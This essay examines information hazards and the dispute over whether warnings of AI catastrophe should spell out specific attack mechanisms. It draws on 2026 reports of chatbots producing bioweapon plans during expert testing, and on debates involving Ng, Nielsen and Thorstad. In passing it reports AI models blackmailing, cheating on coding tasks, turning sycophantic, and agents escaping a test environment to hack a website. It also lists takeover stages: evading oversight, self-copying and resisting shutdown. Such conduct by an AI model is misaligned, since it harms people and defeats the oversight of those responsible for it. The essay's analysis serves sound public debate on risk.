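# Withholding Attack Details and the Demand for Specific AI Catastrophe Mechanisms

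## Information hazards and the reasons a catastrophe scenario may lack detail

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often leave out how it would happen. Some do so on purpose, because the steps that would make the warning convincing would also help anyone planning an attack. Critics answer that nobody can check a claim without its mechanism, the causal steps by which an AI system, or a person using one, would cause the catastrophe. The disagreement occurs in biosecurity, computer security and the debate over human extinction, and much of it depends on an idea from philosophy, the information hazard.

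In 2025, David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, was testing an unreleased chatbot for the AI company that had hired him when the chatbot produced a plan for a biological attack. He later described the episode to the New York Times, whose report The Star reprinted as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). He asked the Times not to name the pathogen or print certain other details because he feared that somebody might try the plan. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the reporters some of his chatbot transcripts but withheld others that he thought too dangerous to share.

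Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the chats shared with the newspaper did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need in order to act. That is in effect a request for the mechanism: which passage would get an attacker past a real obstacle? An ordinary reader cannot say, because the answer lies in the specifics that the scientists kept out of print. (Relman also declined to name the company whose chatbot he had tested, but there he cited a confidentiality agreement. Even one interview can contain two silences with different grounds.)

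### What counts as an information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Many people shorten the term to "infohazard".

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. A plan that could not work is therefore not an information hazard in his sense, unless part of it is sound or it points towards something that is. So anyone who withholds a mechanism as an infohazard is claiming that the mechanism, or part of it, would work, which is usually what the critic doubts.

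Because an information hazard is defined as a risk, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be one even if the technology turns out to be safe, as Michael Aird pointed out in a 2020 explainer for the research group Convergence Analysis. He preferred the term "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and he advised against calling all biological research, for example, an information hazard. Someone who avoids a whole subject in case something in it proves dangerous can claim only a potential information hazard.

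Bostrom lists six ways information can carry risk. Three of them matter for catastrophe warnings, and the example of a film someone has not seen will illustrate all three. Bostrom himself counts spoilers as information hazards.

- A data hazard comes from specific data. In the film, this is the murderer's name. Bostrom's serious examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
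- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. A friend says only that there is a twist, and an alert viewer works out the rest by the half-hour mark. In the same way, Bostrom notes, the bare demonstration that a nuclear bomb is possible can help someone else to build one.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. The clue has been on the film's poster for weeks, and the friend says "look at the poster". An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to search through, and a pointer shortens the search.

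Attention hazards extend the case for silence furthest, because drawing attention to a threat can be dangerous even when the details are already on the internet. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, cite two historical instances. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful and began its own programme. Later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start one. In both cases the alarm was enough, without any leaked technique. These are awkward precedents for anyone who wants to warn the public in general terms and withhold only the steps, because withholding the steps does not remove a hazard that comes from the alarm itself.

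Bostrom also observes that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and look harder at it. He writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because the benefits of the information far outweigh its harms. He adds that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist that their dealings need protection from scrutiny.

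### Uplift, and for whom

Google and OpenAI both replied to the scientists by claiming that uplift was small. Uplift is the added ability to carry out a harmful task that a person gains from an AI system, compared with the other resources available. Google's biology experts judged that the chats Esvelt had obtained from its Gemini model contained public information and were not harmful. OpenAI said that its own example did not "meaningfully increase" anyone's ability to do damage. Uplift can be small even if every sentence in a transcript is accurate. Lewis and colleagues apply much the same test to biology in general, counting information as high-risk only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that widely available information already gives.

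A scientist who spoke anonymously to the Times got about 8,000 words of laboratory instructions from Google's Deep Research tool. He thought the instructions were partly wrong but would still significantly help someone with malicious intent.

The same text may give a novice almost nothing and an expert a good deal, so an uplift claim means little without a description of the attacker. The Times showed its transcripts to seven specialists. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. He doubted that an amateur could do it and worried about AI in the hands of experienced people.

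A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route and with what resources. The resources include money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge, meaning practical skills that people learn in the lab and seldom write down. Lewis and colleagues note that the same biological information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a would-be bioterrorist does. Even with perfect knowledge, only a state-like organisation could build nuclear weapons, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. Some people regard threat models themselves as sensitive. EA Forum's *Information hazard* page lists a February 2025 post titled "Consider keeping your threat models private".

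Uplift measures what a person gains. If the feared attacker is the AI system itself, the threat model has to cover what the system can do and reach instead. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists skills that present systems would have to get much better at, including long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

### A scale of specificity

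"Give more detail" is an ambiguous request because a claim can be stated at several levels of detail. The table shows one claim at five levels, each of which presupposes those above it.

| Level | What the speaker supplies | The claim at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | That the harm could happen | AI could cause deaths on a vast scale. |
| 2. Type of harm | The kind of event | It could do so by helping someone to use a biological weapon. |
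| 3. Causal stages | What has to happen, in order | The person would have to design an agent, produce it and spread it. |
| 4. Bottlenecks | What stops people at each stage now, and grounds for thinking that AI removes the obstacle | Most people lack the laboratory skill for production, and tests show that AI advice makes up for it. |
| 5. Working instructions | Everything needed to carry it out | A protocol that a reader could follow. |

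Adding a probability to a claim does not move it down this table. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. That claim remains at level one, however sound his estimate is.

Most public warnings give little detail. In September 2026, Axios asked how, "exactly", AI would kill everyone, and answered that people could turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. For loss of control, it named a few stages (a rogue system evades oversight, copies itself, and resists attempts to shut it down) but did not explain any of them in detail.

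The critics tend to ask for levels three and four. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN report from 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, wants a "chain of physical evidence" before anyone legislates. Their own objections show what sort of answer would satisfy them. Xing points out that virus assembly fails if the order, the temperature or the environment is wrong, and that law enforcement already controls the supply chains for chemical weapons whose blueprints anyone can find online. Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Each of them has named a bottleneck and asked what gets past it, and neither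 has asked for a recipe. (The philosopher David Thorstad has made requests of this kind too, and met with refusals.)

Some demands for detail concern the conduct of AI companies rather than methods of attack. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that it was vague and unproven, and cited the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting". They wanted evidence about the companies, such as emails, screenshots and occasions on which managers ignored a warning. Such records might be confidential, but they would not normally teach anyone how to mount an attack. An appeal to information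 hazards would therefore be a poor answer to this complaint, and Forlini does not report that Coxon made one.

The hazard is greatest at the bottom of the table. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous because it saves an attacker the most work. Working instructions contain all the pieces. The list of stages at level three seldom includes a piece that is hard to find, and for many threats the list is common knowledge.

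The two sides conflict at level four. Saying that a stage is difficult gives an attacker little help. But if the speaker claims that AI overcomes the difficulty, the critic will want to know how, and a full answer may be the hardest part of the attack to work out. A critic can therefore begin with a reasonable question about a bottleneck and, by refusing to take the speaker's word for it, end up asking for level five, a bind that the scientist Michael Nielsen has described as a paradox. A test can sometimes resolve this by showing that people with AI help got past an obstacle, without revealing what the help was. Nobody can run that test on an AI system that does not yet exist.

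### Four reasons for saying little

Relman and Esvelt had details and thought them dangerous. Of the four reasons, only this one concerns information hazards. A speaker who gives it is claiming that the mechanism exists, that somebody knows it, and that a suitable person could examine it in private.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a different reason. He expects an AI system that improves itself without human help to find methods beyond human imagination, so he considers the details of how it would kill people beside the point. "The worry here is not like what if the AI takes our nukes," he told CNN's reporters. He worries about a system that could start from almost nothing and end up with nuclear weapons of its own, or something more advanced. On this view, nobody is hiding the decisive step, because nobody knows it. If Anyone Builds It's *Should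 we avoid talking about AI dangers*, a page on the website of the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, also rejects the proposal that people stop discussing AI takeover in case future systems learn the idea from their training text. Xing calls appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving", and he has a point to the extent that "it will think of something" fits any obstacle. Still, a prediction can be sound without its details. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing which move will do it. The comparison doesn't settle whether the physical world gives a clever system as much room as a chessboard does, which is the question Xing raises with his objections about laboratories and supply chains.

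A scenario may also lack detail because the speaker thinks many routes to catastrophe exist and none is essential. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligent system might trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Soares suggests an automated laboratory and, elsewhere, self-replicating robots. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, a summary of an analysis by MIT Technology Review, points out that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to guard against a wide range. Someone who reasons this way may be reluctant to develop any single story, since a critic who refutes it will seem to have refuted the whole claim. The reasoning is fair only if at least some of the routes are open, so the speaker should still describe one or two that hold up under examination, and could presumably choose examples that are safe to print.

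Finally, the speaker may have no worked-out mechanism. This need not be dishonest. People often accept their colleagues' word that a risk is serious, and a researcher can be alarmed by the pace of work inside a laboratory without having thought through how it would lead to anyone's death. But in that case there is no mechanism for anyone to check. One contributor to the MIT Technology Review analysis thinks the whole field is in roughly this position on extinction, and sees no realistic pathway from present-day capabilities to everyone's death.

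A person can consistently hold more than one of these views about different risks, for example by keeping a virology protocol out of print while thinking that a superintelligence's methods are unknowable. But it is inconsistent to say that no human could foresee a particular step and also that publishing that step would be reckless. When someone giving a warning switches between these two claims, readers have reason to ask which one they mean.

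The public can't tell these four reasons apart, because it hears a conclusion and perhaps a type of harm, but no mechanism, whether the speaker is guarding a working method or has never had one. Coxon's post would read the same under any of them. Forlini suggests that the post's lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak up without feeling that they carry the burden of proof, which would be a fifth motive that readers couldn't detect. Critics can ask a speaker which reason applies, and this is much safer than asking for the mechanism. It still carries some risk, because a specialist who answers "I know a way and I won't tell you" also tells any listening adversary that a way exists.

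## The case for withholding attack details

Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) describes three "persuasion paradoxes" about risks to human survival. The first explains why a critic's questions can end in a request for the details of an attack. The most direct way to argue that something could cause extinction is to describe a concrete pathway. Each step the speaker fills in strengthens the argument but also makes the pathway easier to follow. Nielsen's example is an antimatter bomb. Saying that a superintelligent system might find a cheap recipe for one is a weak argument. Publishing instructions that almost anyone could verify and follow would make a far stronger case, but it would also create the danger.

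Even partial progress, such as showing that antimatter is a little easier to make than people supposed, slightly helps both the argument and the bomb-maker. Nielsen therefore thinks that people should avoid such arguments altogether. He compares them to an employee whose boss asks him to make the case for his own dismissal, and who is better off making it badly. When an AI investor complained that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go wrong, Nielsen understood the frustration, but he calls the vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve".

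Nielsen says that the paradox would hold even if the worries were baseless, and he does not offer it as evidence that the risk is real. It applies best to attacks that people could carry out now, because an account of how some future system might evade its developers is less useful to a human attacker than a laboratory protocol. However, by Nielsen's third paradox, no pathway that people can describe in detail requires superhuman intelligence.

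His second paradox is that a strong enough argument that a catastrophe will happen tends to make people prevent it, which complicates the case for silence. He suggests that if someone around 1940 had shown convincingly that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. So anyone who withholds a mechanism needs some reason to think that publishing it would help attackers more than it would prompt everyone else to act.

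### Which details help an attacker most

Lewis and colleagues give such reasons for biology. Their principle is that the hardest missing piece is the most hazardous. That piece could be a technique with many uses, or the practical skill needed to make a known technique work, rather than an experimental result. An editor who removes the sensitive data from a paper might therefore leave in what an attacker most needs.

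Information can also replace other resources, such as skilled staff. Advice on why a procedure keeps failing might help an attacker who has plenty of money but no skilled staff more than another scientific discovery would. This is one reason people worry about even chatbots that only explain published methods.

Whether to withhold a detail also depends on how many likely attackers there are and how skilled they are. Lewis and colleagues think it reasonable to share an easily discovered hazard widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably know about it already and defenders may benefit. But publicising even an easy insight can be risky when attackers are numerous and unskilled, since many of them would never have reached it alone.

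Hazards also change over time. In a post on the EA Forum, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish give the example of the smallpox genome. When scientists put it online, nobody could build such a virus from its sequence. DNA synthesis later became cheap, and by then nobody could withdraw the sequence. Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to judge a disclosure by the technology they expect as well as by what exists today. When the degree of hazard is uncertain, they lean towards caution because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it, but they add that information that clarifies the hazard is very valuable.

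### Al-Qaeda, Japan and the danger of drawing attention

These principles concern attack details. The claim that alarm alone can be hazardous rests largely on the examples of al-Qaeda and Japan, and the evidence is stronger for al-Qaeda.

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to its military commander, Mohammed Atef. The Wall Street Journal recovered the letter from an al-Qaeda computer after the fall of the Taliban, and the website 911plus reproduces an extract from a book by Peter Bergen. Zawahiri wrote of chemical and biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", which he said the enemy did by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to produce from easily available materials. A claim about ease of production therefore caught his attention, and people who warn that AI makes biological weapons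 easy to produce are making a similar claim.

But al-Qaeda's interest in unconventional weapons was older than the letter. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. In court testimony printed by The New York Review of Books, a witness said that a visit took place in 1993 or early 1994, and the questioner linked that visit to chemical weapons production. Zawahiri gave no date for the Western alarm, so it may have reached al-Qaeda before then, or he may have simplified the story.

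Al-Qaeda did work on biological weapons. Harmouch writes that a Pakistani microbiologist and a Malaysian former army captain set up a laboratory, but the American invasion of Afghanistan cut its work short. Al-Qaeda never successfully attacked the United States with such weapons. Harmouch, who runs a security consultancy, attributes this to counter-terrorism rather than to any lack of ability. The letter is good evidence that public alarm influenced al-Qaeda's leaders, but it cannot show that they would have ignored biology if Western officials had kept quiet. Some reminders are also beyond anyone's control, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, whose disruption al-Qaeda later commented on.

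The evidence about Japan is close to hearsay. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army’s Biological Warfare Program*, writes only that "it is said" that the signing of the Geneva Protocol in 1925 convinced Ishii Shiro, the army doctor who led the programme, of the need for biological weapons. Ishii also spent two years studying American and European research facilities before the army opened his laboratory in 1932, so he could have got the idea elsewhere. The story is also about one officer, so it doesn't show that Japan as a nation inferred the weapons' value from the treaty. Even if the story is true, the protocol banned the use of these weapons in war, and a fair assessment would weigh the benefits of that ban against its influence on Ishii.

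Despite the attention, Ishii did not succeed easily either. By the end of 1939 his network employed about 10,000 people, but in February 1941 he told his superior that spreading disease deliberately was harder than he had thought.

### Why one person should not decide alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that a researcher who concludes, after weighing all this, that publishing would do more good than harm may still have reason to hold back. The "unilateralist's curse" arises when several people who want the common good could each take an action alone, and each judges it independently and may be mistaken. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one of them overrates it enough, and this becomes more likely as the group grows.

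Suppose the action's true value, V, is negative, and each person's estimate of it is V plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a single person wrongly judges the action worthwhile with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N people does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person errs about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%.

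*Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), a document for newcomers on a biosecurity course, describes a hypothetical case in which twenty-four people discover a hazard and keep it to themselves, but a twenty-fifth spreads it. The same formula gives about a 99% chance that at least one of twenty-five people will spread the hazard.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a real example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Then the staff of the Progressive magazine, who believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. Crawford and colleagues describe a clearer breach of a collective decision. A rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand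 in 1997, after the authorities had refused to approve it for pest control, and officials believe farmers smuggled it in and released it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become reluctant enough to do so that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. In one version of their model, where good and bad actions are equally likely, each of two people should act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. People could instead discuss the decision before acting, but when it concerns an information hazard, the discussion may itself reveal the information they are deciding whether to disclose.

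None of this is an argument against publishing something that well-informed colleagues agree should come out. The curse also works in reverse. When any one person can block an action, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can, too little gets done. Crawford and colleagues describe something like this in discussions of biological risk. Someone objects that a topic is an "info hazard", the conversation stops, and nobody can ask why because the reasons might be hazardous too.

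### What ten years of silence would gain

Disclosing attack details would do less harm if defenders could quickly fix the weaknesses it exposed. In software they usually can, because a company writes one fix and sends it to every copy of the program. Bakerlee and Alexanian expect specific biological weaknesses to be vastly harder to patch. Someone has to invent a vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it and distribute it, and for some threats nobody may manage to invent one.

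They also doubt that knowing about a specific threat would change what defenders do, because cleaner indoor air, better protective equipment and quickly adaptable vaccine platforms would help against many pathogens, including ones nobody has thought of. One exception is a gap that journalists exposed in 2006, when they managed to order fragments of a viral genome from a DNA supplier. Suppliers can respond by improving how they screen orders, and Bakerlee and Alexanian think that publicising the gap was probably worthwhile.

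Bakerlee and Alexanian use an example, which they admit is contrived, to show how much early disclosure might increase risk. In it, a new weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If nobody discloses the design now, others will rediscover it and discuss it widely in exactly ten years, leaving 20 years of exposure. Publishing it today would make that 30 years, or 50% more. Assuming that risk grows in proportion to exposure, they conclude that publication could add 2.5 percentage points to the total 30-year risk.

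That conclusion depends on what "5%" means. If the design alone carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, raising that chance by half does add 2.5 percentage points. But they introduce the figure as a share of the total risk. If the total is 10%, a 5% share is 0.5 percentage points, and raising that share by half adds 0.25. Publication would then raise the total from 10% to 10.25%, which is a tenth of the increase they state. The increase would be 2.5 points only if the total risk were 100%.

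The units error is easy to correct, but a blog post that raised the chance of global catastrophe by even a quarter of a percentage point would still do terrible harm. A more serious problem is that their example leaves out defence. Suppose that publication prompts somebody to develop a countermeasure, which takes eight years whenever the work starts. If the design is published today, the world is exposed from now until year 8. If it is published in year 10, the world is exposed from then until year 18. The exposure lasts eight years in both cases, so publishing today adds none. The table shows the result for other delays.

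| Time from publication to a working defence | Exposure if the design stays private until year 10 | Exposure if someone publishes it now | Extra exposure from publishing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 8 years | 8 years | None |
| 19 years | 19 years | 19 years | None |
| 25 years | 20 years | 25 years | 5 years |
| No defence within 30 years | 20 years | 30 years | 10 years |

If the delay is the same in both cases and under 20 years, withholding the details postpones the danger without shortening it. The calculation alone therefore doesn't justify withholding. The case for withholding depends on the separate claim that some biological weaknesses will go unpatched for decades, which is plausible for some threats and doubtful for others.

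Withholding details can still reduce exposure if a countermeasure would take less time to build later. Ten years of general progress on vaccines might cut an eight-year delay to three, so silence would save five years of exposure. Bakerlee and Alexanian also accept that telling a few people who could build a countermeasure will sometimes be right. If those people need eight years and keep the secret, they finish before the design becomes public. This is a strong argument for withholding details from the public, but only if somebody tells the defenders.

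Other assumptions favour early publication. The example treats every year of exposure as equally dangerous, but Lewis and colleagues point out that a hazard can grow as techniques become cheaper. Eight years of exposure starting in the 2030s could then be worse than eight years starting now.

### Whether attackers will find it anyway

The ten-year figure is a guess about rediscovery, and sceptics may think it far too long. If attackers will soon work the idea out, withholding it mainly keeps defenders ignorant. Bakerlee and Alexanian agree that somebody will probably reveal a given hazard eventually, but they think the wait could be long and valuable. For example, Darwin arrived at natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace did, and the bicycle may have appeared long after people could have thought of it. Bakerlee and Alexanian add that publishing first does not stop a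 less responsible person from publishing too.

People picked these examples of slow ideas in hindsight. Nuclear fission is a counterexample. In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he at first resolved to tell nobody, but he assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. When many specialists have the same tools and question, one person's silence may delay a discovery very little. AI could shorten the delay further. Nielsen expects superintelligent systems to speed up discovery enormously, and if he is right, intervals from Victorian science are a poor guide.

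The strength of the objection depends on the attacker. A state programme with trained biologists may well find what an outside researcher has found without announcing it, so defenders could face a threat they have never heard of. An amateur may never think of the same idea, even if it looks simple to an expert. The case for withholding is therefore strongest when the feared attackers are numerous and unskilled, which is also when people worry most about uplift from chatbots.

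Bakerlee and Alexanian agree that this caution is "awful" for collective reasoning, because it constrains new thinking and makes the field hard for newcomers to understand. But they say that decisions about priorities seldom depend on the mechanics of a speculative threat, and that they have usually learned enough from past weapons programmes. When a group needs a concrete threat to discuss, they suggest using a hypothetical respiratory virus with a 99% fatality rate and the contagiousness of measles, without speculating about its biology.

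Nielsen similarly imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could build something that would destroy the world. People can debate whether such a recipe exists, which depends on physics and present technology, and then whether an AI system could find it, all without anyone writing it down. Nielsen reports that many imaginative scientists find such recipes plausible, but that people's intuitions differ widely. Planners can take the hypothetical virus as given and work out how many masks they would need, but a sceptic who doubts that anyone could make the virus, with or without AI, still has no evidence to examine.

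## The case for demanding a specific, checkable mechanism

A sceptic in that position can ask the people who are worried, as Andrew Ng did in 2023. Ng is a computer scientist who helped launch Google Brain and co-founded the online education company Coursera. That spring, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI scientists had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without explaining how AI would cause it. Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, asked the signatories how it could happen. Ng had the same question. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his newsletter, he wrote that he respected some of the signatories highly and would talk to people who might be able to explain.

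Ng reported his findings at Halloween in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. The people he spoke to had mentioned a bad actor using AI to make a bioweapon, and an AI system driving humans extinct without noticing, as humans have done to other species. Ng called the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He thought they came down to "it could happen", which he couldn't disprove, just as he couldn't prove that radio signals from Earth won't bring hostile aliens. He doesn't say how many people he spoke to. He also doesn't report that any of them withheld details for safety, so the argument from information hazards may never have come up.

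### Ng's calculation

Soon afterwards Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, described the kind of answer he wanted. Someone should list the steps needed for a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each and multiply. He tried it on the story of an AI takeover that ends in human extinction within 100 years:

- One of the world's top AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000).
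- Other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it (less than 1 in 100).
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for example through nuclear weapons (less than 1 in 100).

The product is 1 in 10 million. Ng calls the exercise hypothetical and acknowledges that his assumptions are debatable. Each probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A system that has already fooled every other leading system is probably better than most at getting weapons, so the third figure should be higher than it would be for AI systems in general. The product also covers only one route, and other routes would add to the risk. If all three estimates were 1 in 10, the product would be 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times Ng's.

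Still, a reader can see exactly where to disagree with Ng. It is much harder to see where to disagree with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, which is over a million times Ng's figure and covers a tenth of the time. If Ng's route were the only one, Hubinger would have to put every step above 10%, because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor. But the estimate alone doesn't show whether he thinks that AI systems will probably acquire murderous goals, that nobody will stop them, or both. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a figure of 10% inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If Hubinger's figure is, it may not come from any list of steps. Ng told the Senate that assessing risk needed something better than "taking the average of people's opinions".

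Publishing the steps also lets people revise them. Ng's figure of 1 in 1,000 for the first step rests partly on his observation that advanced AI systems already know that people want them to obey the law. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, an AI company, which Forlini notes would count as a crime if a human had done it. Knowing what people wanted was evidently not enough to prevent the attack. The attack is far from a plan to exterminate anyone, but it is a reason to reconsider Ng's figure.

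None of Ng's three steps would help an attacker. A similar list for biological weapons could be more sensitive, but Ng doesn't ask anyone to publish it. He wants teams in academia and in government agencies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy, to write out the sequences and estimate their odds, with the health and homeland security departments helping with biology. Officials could then "choke off paths" to an attack. Most arguments for withholding details from the public are compatible with this request.

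His own evidence on biology falls short of the standard he sets. He says that most of the biologists he consulted seemed to think a bioweapon would be hard to make even with AI, but he doesn't name them or say how many he consulted. He compares AI advice on the subject to advice on winning an Olympic medal. He also predicts that drug companies will be able to create many cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist can create a capable organism, which would give an early warning. People can at least check this prediction. But a drug has to be safe and effective in patients, whereas a weapon doesn't, so the warning could come late.

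Ng's conclusion has not changed since 2023, but he now spends less time asking for mechanisms and more on why people make the claims. He had mentioned financial incentives from the start, and a year later his Halloween letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, discussed why well-informed people take extreme positions. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that the renewed warnings were "much more science fiction than science" (Asianet Newsable, *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*). In October he said that such talk brings AI companies publicity and investors and helps them persuade governments to block free competitors (NDTV Profit, *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make*, 2026). He called the Hugging Face attack a set of "engineering problems to be solved" and compared AI to aircraft, which engineers made safe by repeatedly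 finding and fixing faults.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings "made up". Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, thought that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of stock market debuts. These suspicions may be right about some companies, but they don't show whether a mechanism exists. They also fit some of the speakers badly. Coxon, for example, gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. Ng and Huang have commercial interests too. Of the critics in the news in 2026, Khlaaf and Xing are closer to what Ng was asking in 2023, with their questions about laboratories, supply chains and nuclear sites. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng writes that he respects the intellectual honesty of someone with a sincere concern about a specific effect of AI, even extinction, even if he deeply disagrees.

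### Thorstad's request for an independent check

David Thorstad, a philosopher, has written a long series of posts arguing that effective altruists exaggerate risks to human survival. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good, and it funds much of the work on catastrophic pandemics. When Thorstad began writing about biology in 2023, he asked prominent members of the movement, including some who worked in biosecurity, what exactly the risk was supposed to be. They told him the details were an information hazard.

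Thorstad then suggested letting an outside body judge, such as a major public health agency or even the CIA. By his account, they also refused that. One of them said they understood why he couldn't believe them if they wouldn't argue for their views in detail, and that they could accept that result.

Only Thorstad's side of these conversations is public, and the people he approached may have had reasons that he doesn't report. They may already have briefed officials, or may not have thought one philosopher's agreement worth the trouble. They might also fear that an agency would leak the idea or take an interest in the weapon for its own purposes. But each of these reasons needs its own defence. The usual argument from information hazards explains why someone wouldn't send a dangerous idea to a blogger, but not why an intelligence service that already guards dangerous secrets couldn't be trusted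 with another. If they refuse to tell either Thorstad or an intelligence service, they have little reason to complain that he remains unconvinced, and the one who spoke frankly to him seems to have accepted this.

### Predictions about earlier systems

A theory can earn some trust without spelling out each step to catastrophe if it correctly predicts something else. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) look for such predictions in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and say they find none. The three co-founded the AI company Mechanize and open by acknowledging that people accuse their work of endangering the world, so they have a stake in whether the book is right.

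Barnett and colleagues summarise the book as arguing that AI systems trained by methods like today's will end up with preferences very unlike ours, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a real hostile superintelligence as proof. But if the theory makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems", they regard it as "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning in practice that no result could count against it.

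Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems in their online appendix. Their six examples of "alien drives" include a model that resorted to blackmail, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that became extremely flattering after an update. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are rare and recognisably human failings. They also reject the book's claim that, because developers train a system to be friendly, its friendly behaviour reveals little about its motives. By that logic, they say, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone. But this comparison leaves out the effect of training, which is more like an employer picking the colleague from thousands of candidates because she brought cookies. In that case, we could infer less about her character from the cookies.

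Barnett and colleagues also weaken their own charge that the theory is untestable. They say people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and they count this as evidence against the theory. If that is evidence against it, the theory is at least partly testable. Their better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares neither foresaw language models nor predicted that models this capable would be easy to make friendly, and have since treated each new result as compatible with what they always believed. Anyone can answer that complaint by writing down in advance which results would change their mind.

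A reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues on the EA Forum objected that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, since dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a test, sceptics dismiss the test as artificial. The objection is fair, and a sound deduction does give grounds for concern. But its premises still need support, and researchers can use smaller systems to investigate premises about how training shapes motives. A theory that dangerous motives stay hidden until it is too late can explain away any amount of good behaviour, which is why the philosopher John Danaher has compared such reasoning to a defence of God against the evidence of evil.

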